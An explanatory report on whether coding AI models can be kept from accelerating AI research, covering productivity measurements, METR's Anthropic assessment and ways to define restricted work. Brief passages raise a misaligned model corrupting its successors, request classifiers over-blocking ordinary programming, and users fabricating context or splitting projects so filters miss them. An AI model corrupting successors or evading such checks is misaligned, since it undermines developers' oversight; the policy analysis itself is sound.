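# Preventing code-capable AI models from being used to accelerate AI research and development

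## Why a model that can code can help build better AI

Code-capable AI models can write, run and repair software over long tasks with little help. Companies sell them mainly to programmers, but the same skill is useful for building AI models, because programs gather a model's training data, train it, test it and serve it to users. AI research and development means all the work of making AI models, from ideas and experiments to training code, data, chips and evaluation. Capability research is the part that aims to make models more capable, as opposed to safer or better understood.

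Companies that train frontier models (the most capable models of their time) now use their own models for much of this work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that capabilities at one of these companies, Anthropic, have lately improved about twice as fast as in the year before. Some researchers and executives would like models to remain useful for coding without accelerating AI research. Whether this is possible depends a good deal on how much of AI research is coding.

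### One improvement, from idea to finished model

Language models process text using attention, a mechanism that lets each word draw on the words before it. The computation this requires grows roughly with the square of the text's length. Sparse attention reduces it by letting each word draw on only some of the earlier ones. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) presented eight researchers with the sample task of replacing ordinary attention with sparse attention. One of them had spent at least a month on variants of this task.

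Someone first has to come up with the idea and decide that reducing the compute needed to read long texts is worth a team's time. This work requires judgment but takes few hours. Most of Owen's interviewees stressed how much planning matters, but they described it as quick compared with carrying out the plan.

The next step, changing the code, is demanding software engineering. An engineer rewrites the attention part of the model's program, connects it to the rest of the code, and looks for bugs, some of which produce wrong numbers without raising an error. The new version also has to run fast, which requires chip-level code, meaning short programs that control how a processor moves and multiplies numbers.

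Next the team trains a small model, or adjusts an existing one, once with the old attention and once with the new, and compares the two. Setting up this experiment also requires writing code. Running it takes computing power ("compute"), which is scarce even when each experiment is small, because many experiments share the same chips.

Interpreting the results again requires judgment. If the new version is faster but slightly worse on short texts, the cause may be the idea, a bug or chance. A gain in a small model may also disappear in a large one. One of Owen's researchers wondered what to conclude when an AI agent (a model that works through a task by itself, using tools) reports a failed experiment, since the design might be bad or the agent might have made a mistake.

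If the result holds up, the team builds the change into a large training run. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. In post-training, developers refine the model for particular tasks and behaviors. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, credit post-training techniques with a growing part of recent progress. Training infrastructure is the software that spreads the work over thousands of chips and restarts it when some fail. Compute matters most in the large run, which can last three months or more (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). Better code shortens the run but doesn't remove the need for the chips.

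In the last step, evaluation, programs test the new model on a large set of questions and tasks, and people decide which tests matter and whether the results justify a release.

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), an attempt by the research group Epoch AI to list everything that AI researchers do, contains more than sixty tasks in six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. It does not sort the tasks by pretraining and post-training, partly because jobs such as writing experiment code turn up at every stage. There is therefore no single "AI research" stage that a rule could restrict.

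AI research tasks nonetheless have coding in common. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay on the automation of AI research, starts from the premise that much of the work is software engineering, and Owen's interviewees mostly agreed that engineering takes up the bulk of the time. But models can do worse at writing code than at other parts of the work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, an account of the company's own use of agents up to October 2026, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them and 25% in writing the code that serves models to users.

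Judgment is the weaker skill, at least on the evidence of *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Its research team gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and compute to answer them. The papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents proposed directions that impressed these reviewers, but dropped them based on poor or synthetic data and never really changed course afterwards. The test covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers they were judging.

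People disagree about how much this weakness limits what models can contribute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that people still choose the goals but argues that breakthroughs are rare and that most progress is incremental, made by scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it, and trying again. If so, a model without much research taste can still do most of the work that advances the field.

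### Why faster coding does not speed up progress by the same amount

Cotra sets out the arithmetic with a simple model. Write a frontier model's capability as

capability = M × C,

where C is the compute that goes into training and M is a multiplier for better algorithms (sparse attention would add a little to M). Researchers raise M by having ideas and testing them, so its growth depends on their labor L and on the compute X available for experiments. If both inputs matter equally,

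growth rate of M ∝ √L × √X.

With X fixed, M grows twice as fast when researchers work four times as fast, and three times as fast when they work nine times as fast. This square-root relationship is an assumption that nobody has measured well. It is more certain that the growth of M speeds up by less than the researchers do. Anthropic describes the same effect as Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. As Anthropic's models produced more code, human review of that code became a bottleneck.

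A second effect works in the opposite direction, because better models can immediately help develop their successors. Chan and colleagues summarize the balance with a number, r, which measures the returns to research effort once AI does all the research. If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same pace, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates. Estimates from three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and there were no other bottlenecks, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half after full automation. Those are big assumptions, and Chan and colleagues themselves call the data limited and the evidence on compute mixed. They add that hard-to-automate tasks and long training runs could hold progress back.

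### Wanting the code without the acceleration

The simplest response would be to withhold code-capable models altogether, but hardly anyone wants that. Most of the economy runs on software, and good coding models also protect that software. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks.

Some proposals also favor code on safety grounds. They would confine powerful AI to domains where a computer can formally check the answers, such as code, mathematics and hardware design. The idea goes back to two papers with wider aims, one of which is *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023). *Provably safe systems* proposes that AI write "proof-carrying code", software that comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a stated specification. People would keep control of the specification, with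 help from AI. Secure hardware would check the proof and run only code that has a valid one. Checking a proof takes little compute and requires no trust in whoever wrote it, because even a far more intelligent system cannot prove a falsehood.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this to three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, given the world model. The guarantee may be a full proof or a bound on the probability of harm.

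Restricting a model to checkable work would rule out a lot, including most persuasion and most dealings with the physical world, but it would not by itself rule out AI research. For example, a model could write new chip-level code for attention and prove that it gives the same output as the old code in half the time. The proof would be sound and the work would be permitted, but the code would still make the next training run cheaper. The proof would cover only the program's behavior and not the abilities of any model later trained with it.

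Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work that AI automates, partly because so much of it has clear measures of success. Restricting models to checkable tasks would therefore still allow the part of AI research they already do best. The safety specification could forbid AI research, but someone would have to define AI research formally. Tegmark and Omohundro instead foresee slowing AI progress by controlling the chips that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and their supply chains.

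### The case for prevention

The argument for allowing the coding and preventing the acceleration rests on four premises:

1. Coding ability speeds up AI research.
2. Faster AI research raises risk.
3. Developers or regulators can tell the unwanted use apart from the rest.
4. A rule can reach the people and companies that matter.

All four have to hold, and a critic may reject any of them. The second is the one that gives the others their point.

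The main concern, as Chan and colleagues argue, is that a sharp acceleration of AI research would bring forward the dangers of advanced AI without bringing forward all of the protections. For example, AI could speed up the design of both a virus and its vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to patients one by one. They also warn that as people do less of the research, they lose the chances and the expertise to notice when something is wrong with a model, and that a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from what its makers intended) could corrupt its successors. A state or company that accelerates alone could also gain a lead that no rival, court or legislature can check.

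Some people inside AI companies share this worry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-authored that paper, and *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports his call for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

The main reason to doubt that this acceleration should be prevented is that it could also help safety. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. In an experiment that supports this view, Anthropic gave agents an open safety problem: how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored solutions by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly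 $18,000 of compute.

The result is impressive but has two limits. The method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule. The second limit seems more serious. The objection holds only if safety work speeds up at least as much as capability work, but agents do best where success is easy to score. Many safety questions, such as whether a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, cannot easily be scored. OpenAI itself says it cannot assume safety will keep pace.

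Chan and colleagues also concede that AI may become superhuman in a few fields long before it does so generally, which would give society time to respond, and that experiments, supply chains and regulation would slow the spread of new technology. They acknowledge that faster progress would bring medical cures sooner, so delay would have a downside. On balance, the premise looks plausible but unproven. It is strongest when research moves too fast for people to supervise, and weaker as a claim about every increase in speed.

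### Four measures and two aims

Four kinds of measure are meant to put the argument into practice. A use restriction is a rule in a contract, policy or access program on who may use a model and for what. A request filter is an automated check on each request that can block it or change how the developer serves it, for example by passing it to a less capable model. A capability threshold is a level of ability, or of observed effect, at which a company's frontier safety framework (its published policy on dangerous capabilities) requires stronger safeguards. Monitoring of internal deployment tracks how a developer uses its own models, including unreleased ones.

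These measures aim either to stop outsiders from using a model for AI research or to stop the developer from doing so. Use restrictions and request filters mostly act on customers, while thresholds and internal monitoring can act on the developer. The law has also begun to address developers' own use. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), California requires large frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

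A developer can restrict others from using its models for AI research while continuing to use them itself. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard made this complaint about Anthropic in June 2026, in a thread that Willison (2026) reproduces. Howard, who does not want a slowdown, argued that a company which does want one should bar itself from using the top-ranked model for frontier research and give everyone else access. He claimed that this would hold the frontier still "by definition", but a rival with access to the best model could use it to build a better one. His complaint still has merit, because a leader that restricts others while using its own best model advances the frontier and widens its lead.

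Anthropic's handling of METR's investigation shows the same asymmetry. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's heavy redactions partly by saying that the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Withholding them may well slow competitors without slowing Anthropic.

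## How much AI research coding models already do

The case for prevention starts from the premise that models' coding ability speeds up AI research. People test this premise with three measures, which they often confuse. Single-task success is how often a model completes a given task. Productivity uplift is how much more one worker produces with AI than without it. The acceleration factor is the pace of AI progress divided by an earlier reference pace. How much of that factor is due to AI has to be estimated separately.

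The three can differ a lot even within one company. In October 2026, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR, which had just studied the company for eleven weeks, put Anthropic's acceleration factor at about 2.

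### Success on single tasks

Anthropic measured a 76% success rate on its hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, Tom's Hardware reports. The company also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. This is a single test, and it doesn't mean Anthropic's real training runs became 52 times faster.

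In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete tasks from actual research work. In October 2026, they completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents did far better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves models. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the 46% does not apply to research as a whole.

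The uplift from an agent depends on its success rate and on how long researchers spend checking its work and redoing what failed. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and the researcher does the failed tasks by hand, the average task takes 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 ≈ 2.1 hours of the researcher's time, which makes the researcher about 1.4 times as fast. Quicker checking would increase this speedup, and undetected mistakes would reduce it.

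Anthropic also reported, in an October 2026 securities filing, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In September it had estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The second figure is more relevant here but less reliable, because it rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Neither figure measures uplift, since engineers who no longer type code still have to decide what to build and review the result, and the work Claude leads may not be the work that matters most.

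### What experiments and surveys show about uplift

The cleanest way to measure uplift is a randomized experiment, in which chance decides whether someone may use AI on a given task. METR ran one in early 2025, and Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in open-source software projects that they knew well. The tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%.

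Those tools are long out of date, so the trial is now better evidence about self-reports than about AI. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). Programmers from the original study finished about 18% sooner with AI and new recruits about 4% sooner, but both estimates were compatible with no effect.

METR considers even these results unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. The experiment therefore missed much of the work where AI helps most, and METR thinks its estimates are likely a lower bound. This kind of experiment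 gets harder to run as AI tools improve.

Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people's impressions. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable respondents' work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording.

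Self-reports tend to overstate how much AI helps, partly because people count the time saved on a task without considering how much the task was worth. AI makes some tasks so quick that people take on work they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard and count the time saved as a huge speedup, even though the project hardly needed a dashboard.

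People are also bad at judging how long they would have taken without AI. In the 2025 trial they were off by about 40 percentage points. METR examined seven survey respondents who reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could see the public results of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the value of their work. METR's own employees, who know about this research, gave lower estimates than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

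AI companies' own surveys have similar weaknesses. METR (2026), in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, objected to the staff survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. In March 2026, Anthropic employees reported a median fourfold gain in output. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, says that, taken literally, this would mean the AI tools were as valuable to Anthropic as having its technical staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The essay calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

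The twelvefold figure from October is an even less reliable measurement. It comes from informal polls on the company's chat system. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them and because one person's gain is not the same as the company's.

### Why a large uplift can mean a modest acceleration

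Even an accurate figure for uplift would overstate the effect on research as a whole. Amdahl's law shows why. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose coding is half the work and becomes 10 times faster. A job that took ten hours now takes five hours for everything else and half an hour for the coding, so the whole is about 1.8 times faster. If the coding took no time at all, the whole would still be only twice as fast.

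The same reasoning applies to a company as to a worker, because research needs chips as well as people. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI speeds up engineering 1.6-fold but overall AI progress only about 1.15-fold.

Amdahl's law is too pessimistic in one respect, because it applies to a fixed mix of work, and researchers who can produce code more easily use more of it. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to account for this in a model that some colleagues there dispute. Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If research required code and other work in fixed proportions, and each initially took half the time, code output could at most double, because the other work would limit it. An eightfold increase suggests that researchers have shifted toward methods that use more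 code, or that much of the new code is worth little.

Kwa's simplest version of the model is

U = M^β,

where U is the uplift of a researcher, M is the growth in code output and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is √8, or about 2.8. The model assumes that AI helps with nothing but code, so any help with other work would raise the estimate. The result hardly changes under different assumptions about how easily code can replace other work. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, U falls to between about 2.3 and 2.7.

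Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. AI may also write longer programs to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers with AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task, though this estimate is very uncertain. Correcting for the extra length lowers the uplift to about 2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

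To get from uplift to the pace of research, Kwa borrows a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher:

acceleration ≈ L^0.55 × X^0.45.

Here L is the uplift in research labor and X is the increase in compute. The formula is close to the square-root rule that Cotra uses. With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times faster. Doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5.

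The rule also helps check the more extreme figures. If Anthropic's researchers were 12 times as productive, the company should be progressing nearly 4 times as fast as before, well above METR's estimate. In its October filing, Anthropic put daily code per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level. Under Kwa's formula, that would mean an uplift of almost 7 and a near tripling of the pace. It seems more likely that each extra line of code is now worth much less, which would make code output a poor guide to research output.

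### METR's assessment at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time researchers at the company between mid-August and late October, and they conducted about fifteen interviews. According to METR's summary, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys, code output, spending on AI agents, and internal documents on what agents had contributed by themselves. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

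METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends a good deal on the choice of analysis. Alternative choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later speedup, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and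 October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

This result draws partly on unreleased internal models. These newer models continue the steeper trend, which makes it hard to argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone would fit that explanation. Anthropic published an estimate of 1.7 with Haiku 5.5, and the internal models raised it to 1.9.

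METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though this is an informed judgment and not a measurement. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious rival explanation, was not the cause. But it thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. The interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but they have the weaknesses described above.

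If AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling in the speed of progress, it has by itself made progress about 1.7 to 1.8 times faster, depending on how one divides the credit. Under Greenblatt's rule, that speedup requires a researcher uplift of about 2.5 to 3, and Kwa reached a similar number from code output. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because Kwa's estimate is for the spring and both calculations rest on data from Anthropic. The result also surprised the people who produced it, which probably counts for more. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

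The assessment's biggest weakness is that outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but called the information commercially sensitive. Halfway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. That check would have helped answer the objection that faster AI research also speeds up safety work.

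With so much missing, a lot depends on whether readers trust METR. It took no payment from Anthropic but used the company's models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR notes that it could lose future access to companies by criticizing redactions. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR still criticized Anthropic, saying the company's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

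METR also says its estimate could be too high, because the index focuses on tasks with checkable answers or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It says the estimate could instead be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes lagged behind what models can do in practice.

Anthropic's staff told METR that they mainly use AI as an assistant, which may be the most important finding for the premise that coding ability speeds up AI research. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". If METR is right, a company can roughly double its pace without an autonomous AI researcher, and rules that apply only to fully automated research would miss most of today's acceleration.

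### Do computing power and judgment still hold research back?

The main argument against expecting much more acceleration is that compute and research judgment are bottlenecks. Researchers who write code faster want to run more experiments, but they share a limited number of chips. Under Greenblatt's rule, doubling the uplift again without more compute would make research only about 1.5 times faster. METR had expected diminishing returns and dependence on compute to prevent a marked acceleration.

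However, Kwa estimates that the supply of compute triples each year. Under the same rule, this growth multiplies the total input to research by about 1.6 each year, even with no further uplift. Progress may not speed up by the same factor, because ideas get harder to find and earlier progress also relied on growing compute. Still, a shortage of chips today won't necessarily keep limiting research, and coding models can ease the shortage by making experiments run more efficiently.

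In its April 2026 technical document for Mythos Preview, Anthropic described its acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment" and well short of a doubling. The Decoder quotes the company as calling it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and architectures could produce good research judgment.

How much this matters depends on how much of the work is judgment. If judgment takes a tenth of researchers' time and never speeds up, Amdahl's law limits their productivity gain to tenfold, far above the estimates that seem credible today. The limit would be lower if poor judgment also wasted the extra experiments. People can prevent some of that waste by choosing research directions themselves, as they still do at Anthropic.

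METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and found no evidence of significant ones. It is not confident in this conclusion because its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

The finding is consistent with Amdahl's law. Limited compute and judgment can reduce the effect of faster coding without stopping progress, which can explain why Anthropic's pace has only about doubled while its employees report much larger gains. METR thinks it may have missed important bottlenecks, but it sees a significant risk that more capable models will increase the acceleration further.

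## Which coding counts as AI capability research

The third premise of the case for prevention is that developers or regulators can tell the unwanted use from other uses. Capability research is work that aims to make models more capable, but nobody can determine that aim from a piece of code. A rule therefore has to define capability research by something an observer can check: the content of the work, its purpose, who does it, or its scale.

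### Four ways to draw the line

A content line restricts listed kinds of work no matter who does it. Anthropic's classifier for its Fable 5 model works this way, and Anthropic gives pretraining pipelines, training infrastructure and AI chip design as examples of what it targets. Applying such a line requires reading the request and perhaps the files that come with it. A company that sells access to a model already receives both, which makes the line much easier to apply.

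A rule based on the content of code doesn't account for the purpose of the work. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Behnam Neyshabur, a former research lead at Anthropic, who complained that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would lose help with the AI part of their work. Anthropic says its classifier should not affect the vast majority of AI research, so the complaint may overstate the effect of this particular rule. But code for training a medical model looks much like code for training any other model.

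Lists also go out of date. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the programmer Jonathon Ready (2026) points out that CLIP, a model that links images to text, was a frontier research project five years ago. Ready now adapts it for a small travel app that Ready runs.

A rule based on purpose restricts work meant to make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, which is closest to what people worry about. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that research restrictions should ideally target only work that raises general capabilities, so that society keeps the benefits of other AI.

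Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, have drafted a treaty that would restrict only research that materially advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. To help settle unclear cases, the draft also names particular kinds of restricted work, such as designing more efficient AI chips, and creates a standing body that can interpret the boundary and move it.

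Purpose is hard to observe because a company that sells access to a model mostly relies on what its customers tell it. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, warns that users can easily fabricate the context a safety system uses to infer their intentions. A definition based on purpose also misses work that speeds up training by accident.

A developer knows far more about its own projects than about outsiders' projects. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that one classifier could label the jobs that staff submit to the company's chips, and another could label the logs of its internal agents. Companies might sort the same activity differently, which would make their reports hard to compare. Still, a restriction based on the purpose of the work looks much more workable for the developer than for outsiders.

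An actor line classifies coding by which person or company is doing it. Chan and colleagues think stronger reporting and auditing are most warranted for companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or exceed some meaningful threshold of it. A regulator can easily find these companies because there are few of them. To apply an actor line, a company selling model access has to verify its customers' identities and know whom they work for. The line misses newcomers, and it covers all of a listed company's coding, including work on payroll software.

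If the line applies to individual researchers, the number of people it covers depends on who counts as a researcher. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and that millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. AI agents complicate the count. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that agents are trivial to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, although monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and moral objections.

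A scale line limits computing power, which the draft treaty measures by the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring, and runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. Inspectors would have to know where the chips are and roughly what they are doing, but they would not have to judge anyone's code.

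What a scale line misses is better methods. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. After t years, a run of size C therefore achieves what once took

3ᵗ × C.

After two years, a training run at the legal limit would achieve as much as one that uses 9 × 10²⁴ operations today, about twice what DeepSeek-R1 used. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about 7-fold by itself. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as compute, though they call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea".

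### Seven hard cases

Simple versions of the four rules show where they disagree. Suppose the content rule covers pretraining, large-scale training infrastructure and chip-level code for AI chips. The purpose rule covers work meant to make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train. The actor rule covers all work at companies that train frontier models, and the scale rule covers any job that uses more than 10²⁴ operations. In each case, an engineer at a frontier developer does the work unless the case names someone else.

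| Case | Content | Purpose | Actor | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up trains a search reranker | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| A faster matrix-multiplication routine | Restrict if written for AI chips | Depends on why the engineer wrote it | Restrict | Allow |
| A general compiler fix | Allow | Allow | Restrict | Allow |
| A bug in a distributed database | Allow | Restrict if the fix is meant to help training | Restrict | Allow |
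| A tool for inspecting a model's internals | Allow | Allow | Restrict | Allow |
| Training environments for safer behavior | Allow | Allow | Restrict | Allow, except in a very large run |
| A university reproduces a training method | Restrict if it involves pretraining | Unclear | Allow | Allow |

A reranker is a small model that sorts search results by relevance. All four rules, as written, allow the start-up to train one, but a content rule could easily block it by mistake because the start-up's training code resembles a small version of a frontier developer's. Ready, who trained a reranker for the travel app, complains that Anthropic gives examples of frontier development without drawing a clear boundary.

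Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power* quotes SemiAnalysis, an AI industry research firm, as saying that Fable 5's filters were catching the firm's programming work on GPU inference (running trained models on graphics chips). Anthropic's technical document for the model does not include inference among its examples. If SemiAnalysis is right, either the filter made a mistake or the real boundary is wider than the examples suggest.

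Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in training a language model, but weather forecasts and computer graphics also depend on it. An engineer might write a faster routine for forecasting, and a team might use the same code, unchanged, to train a language model the next day.

A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for the processor. A compiler fix that makes every program 2% faster also makes training code 2% faster if the training team uses that compiler. The actor rule restricts this fix at a frontier developer but allows it from a volunteer elsewhere, and the developer can then download it. The rule would therefore greatly inconvenience the developer while doing little to slow its research.

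A distributed database stores information across many machines. Its bugs are the same whether it holds hotel bookings or training data, so a content rule can't distinguish the two uses. A purpose rule can distinguish them only if someone knows what the database is for.

In the university case, the content rule conflicts with a rule based on the actor. Reproducing a published method may involve writing a pretraining pipeline, which the content rule restricts, but a university is not a frontier developer. Considering purpose doesn't resolve the conflict. The researchers may only want to check a published result, and a reproduction might not materially advance anything under the draft treaty's wording, but if they release a working copy, other people can build on it.

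The scale rule allows almost everything in the table because writing and testing code takes very little compute. The rule applies later, when someone uses the code in a large training run. It therefore doesn't identify which coding to restrict, though if it works, that question becomes less urgent.

Combining lines removes some of these errors. Wybitul proposes sorting a model's outputs into risk categories and releasing the risky ones only to users with suitable credentials. For example, a virology answer might go only to someone at a recognized research facility. This fits AI research less well. Working at a recognized virology laboratory is a reason to trust someone with virology, but people who work at leading AI companies are among those most able to accelerate AI. Credentials could help the start-up and the university, but they would not help decide which of a frontier developer's many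 tasks to restrict.

### Why a large project can look ordinary

Engineers routinely divide a large system into parts they can write and test separately. Someone who works on one part often doesn't need to know what the rest is for. A system for training models has to read files, move data between machines, restart failed jobs, record measurements and draw charts. Banks and weather services also need programs that do these things.

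In the sparse-attention project described earlier, the rewritten attention code is recognizably about language models, but the program that schedules the experiments and the chart that compares the results are not. An expert who saw only the request for the chart could not tell what the chart was for, even if the person asking was not hiding anything.

Wybitul describes a similar problem in biology, where someone can split a harmful question into several mundane ones. But a single answer about a dangerous virus may be harmful by itself. In AI research, the main concern is the speed of the whole project, and each chart or bug fix adds a little to it. Assessing requests one at a time could therefore miss most of the acceleration, even if every assessment were correct.

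Seeing more of a project can help identify restricted work, but it can also mislead. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the company's checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results. If an engineer fixes an ordinary database bug in a folder full of training code, the surrounding files may make the fix look like restricted work. Restricted work may also look ordinary if it involves a general-purpose tool in a project that never mentions AI.

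When a model does the research itself, there may be no series of human requests to examine, because one person can set a broad goal and leave agents to divide up the work. *The Closing Window* argues that restrictions focused on human researchers would then be far less effective. Inspectors would have to watch what models do. Scher and colleagues consider it much harder to verify that an existing model isn't doing dangerous research than to verify that nobody is training a new one.

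### What a broad line costs safety research

A broader definition, covering most of the code that people use to train and study models, would catch much of what a narrow one misses, but it would also cover safety research, because safety researchers use the same code. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* counts safety work as part of AI research and development, and describes the same steps for safety and capability research.

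Two of the hard cases show how much code safety research and capability research can share. A tool for inspecting a model's internals loads the model and records the numbers inside it as it processes many examples of text. An engineer can use the same tool to find out why a new model performs badly. A training environment is a simulated task with a program that scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. To teach honesty instead of better coding, a researcher writes a different task and scoring rule but can keep most of the other software.

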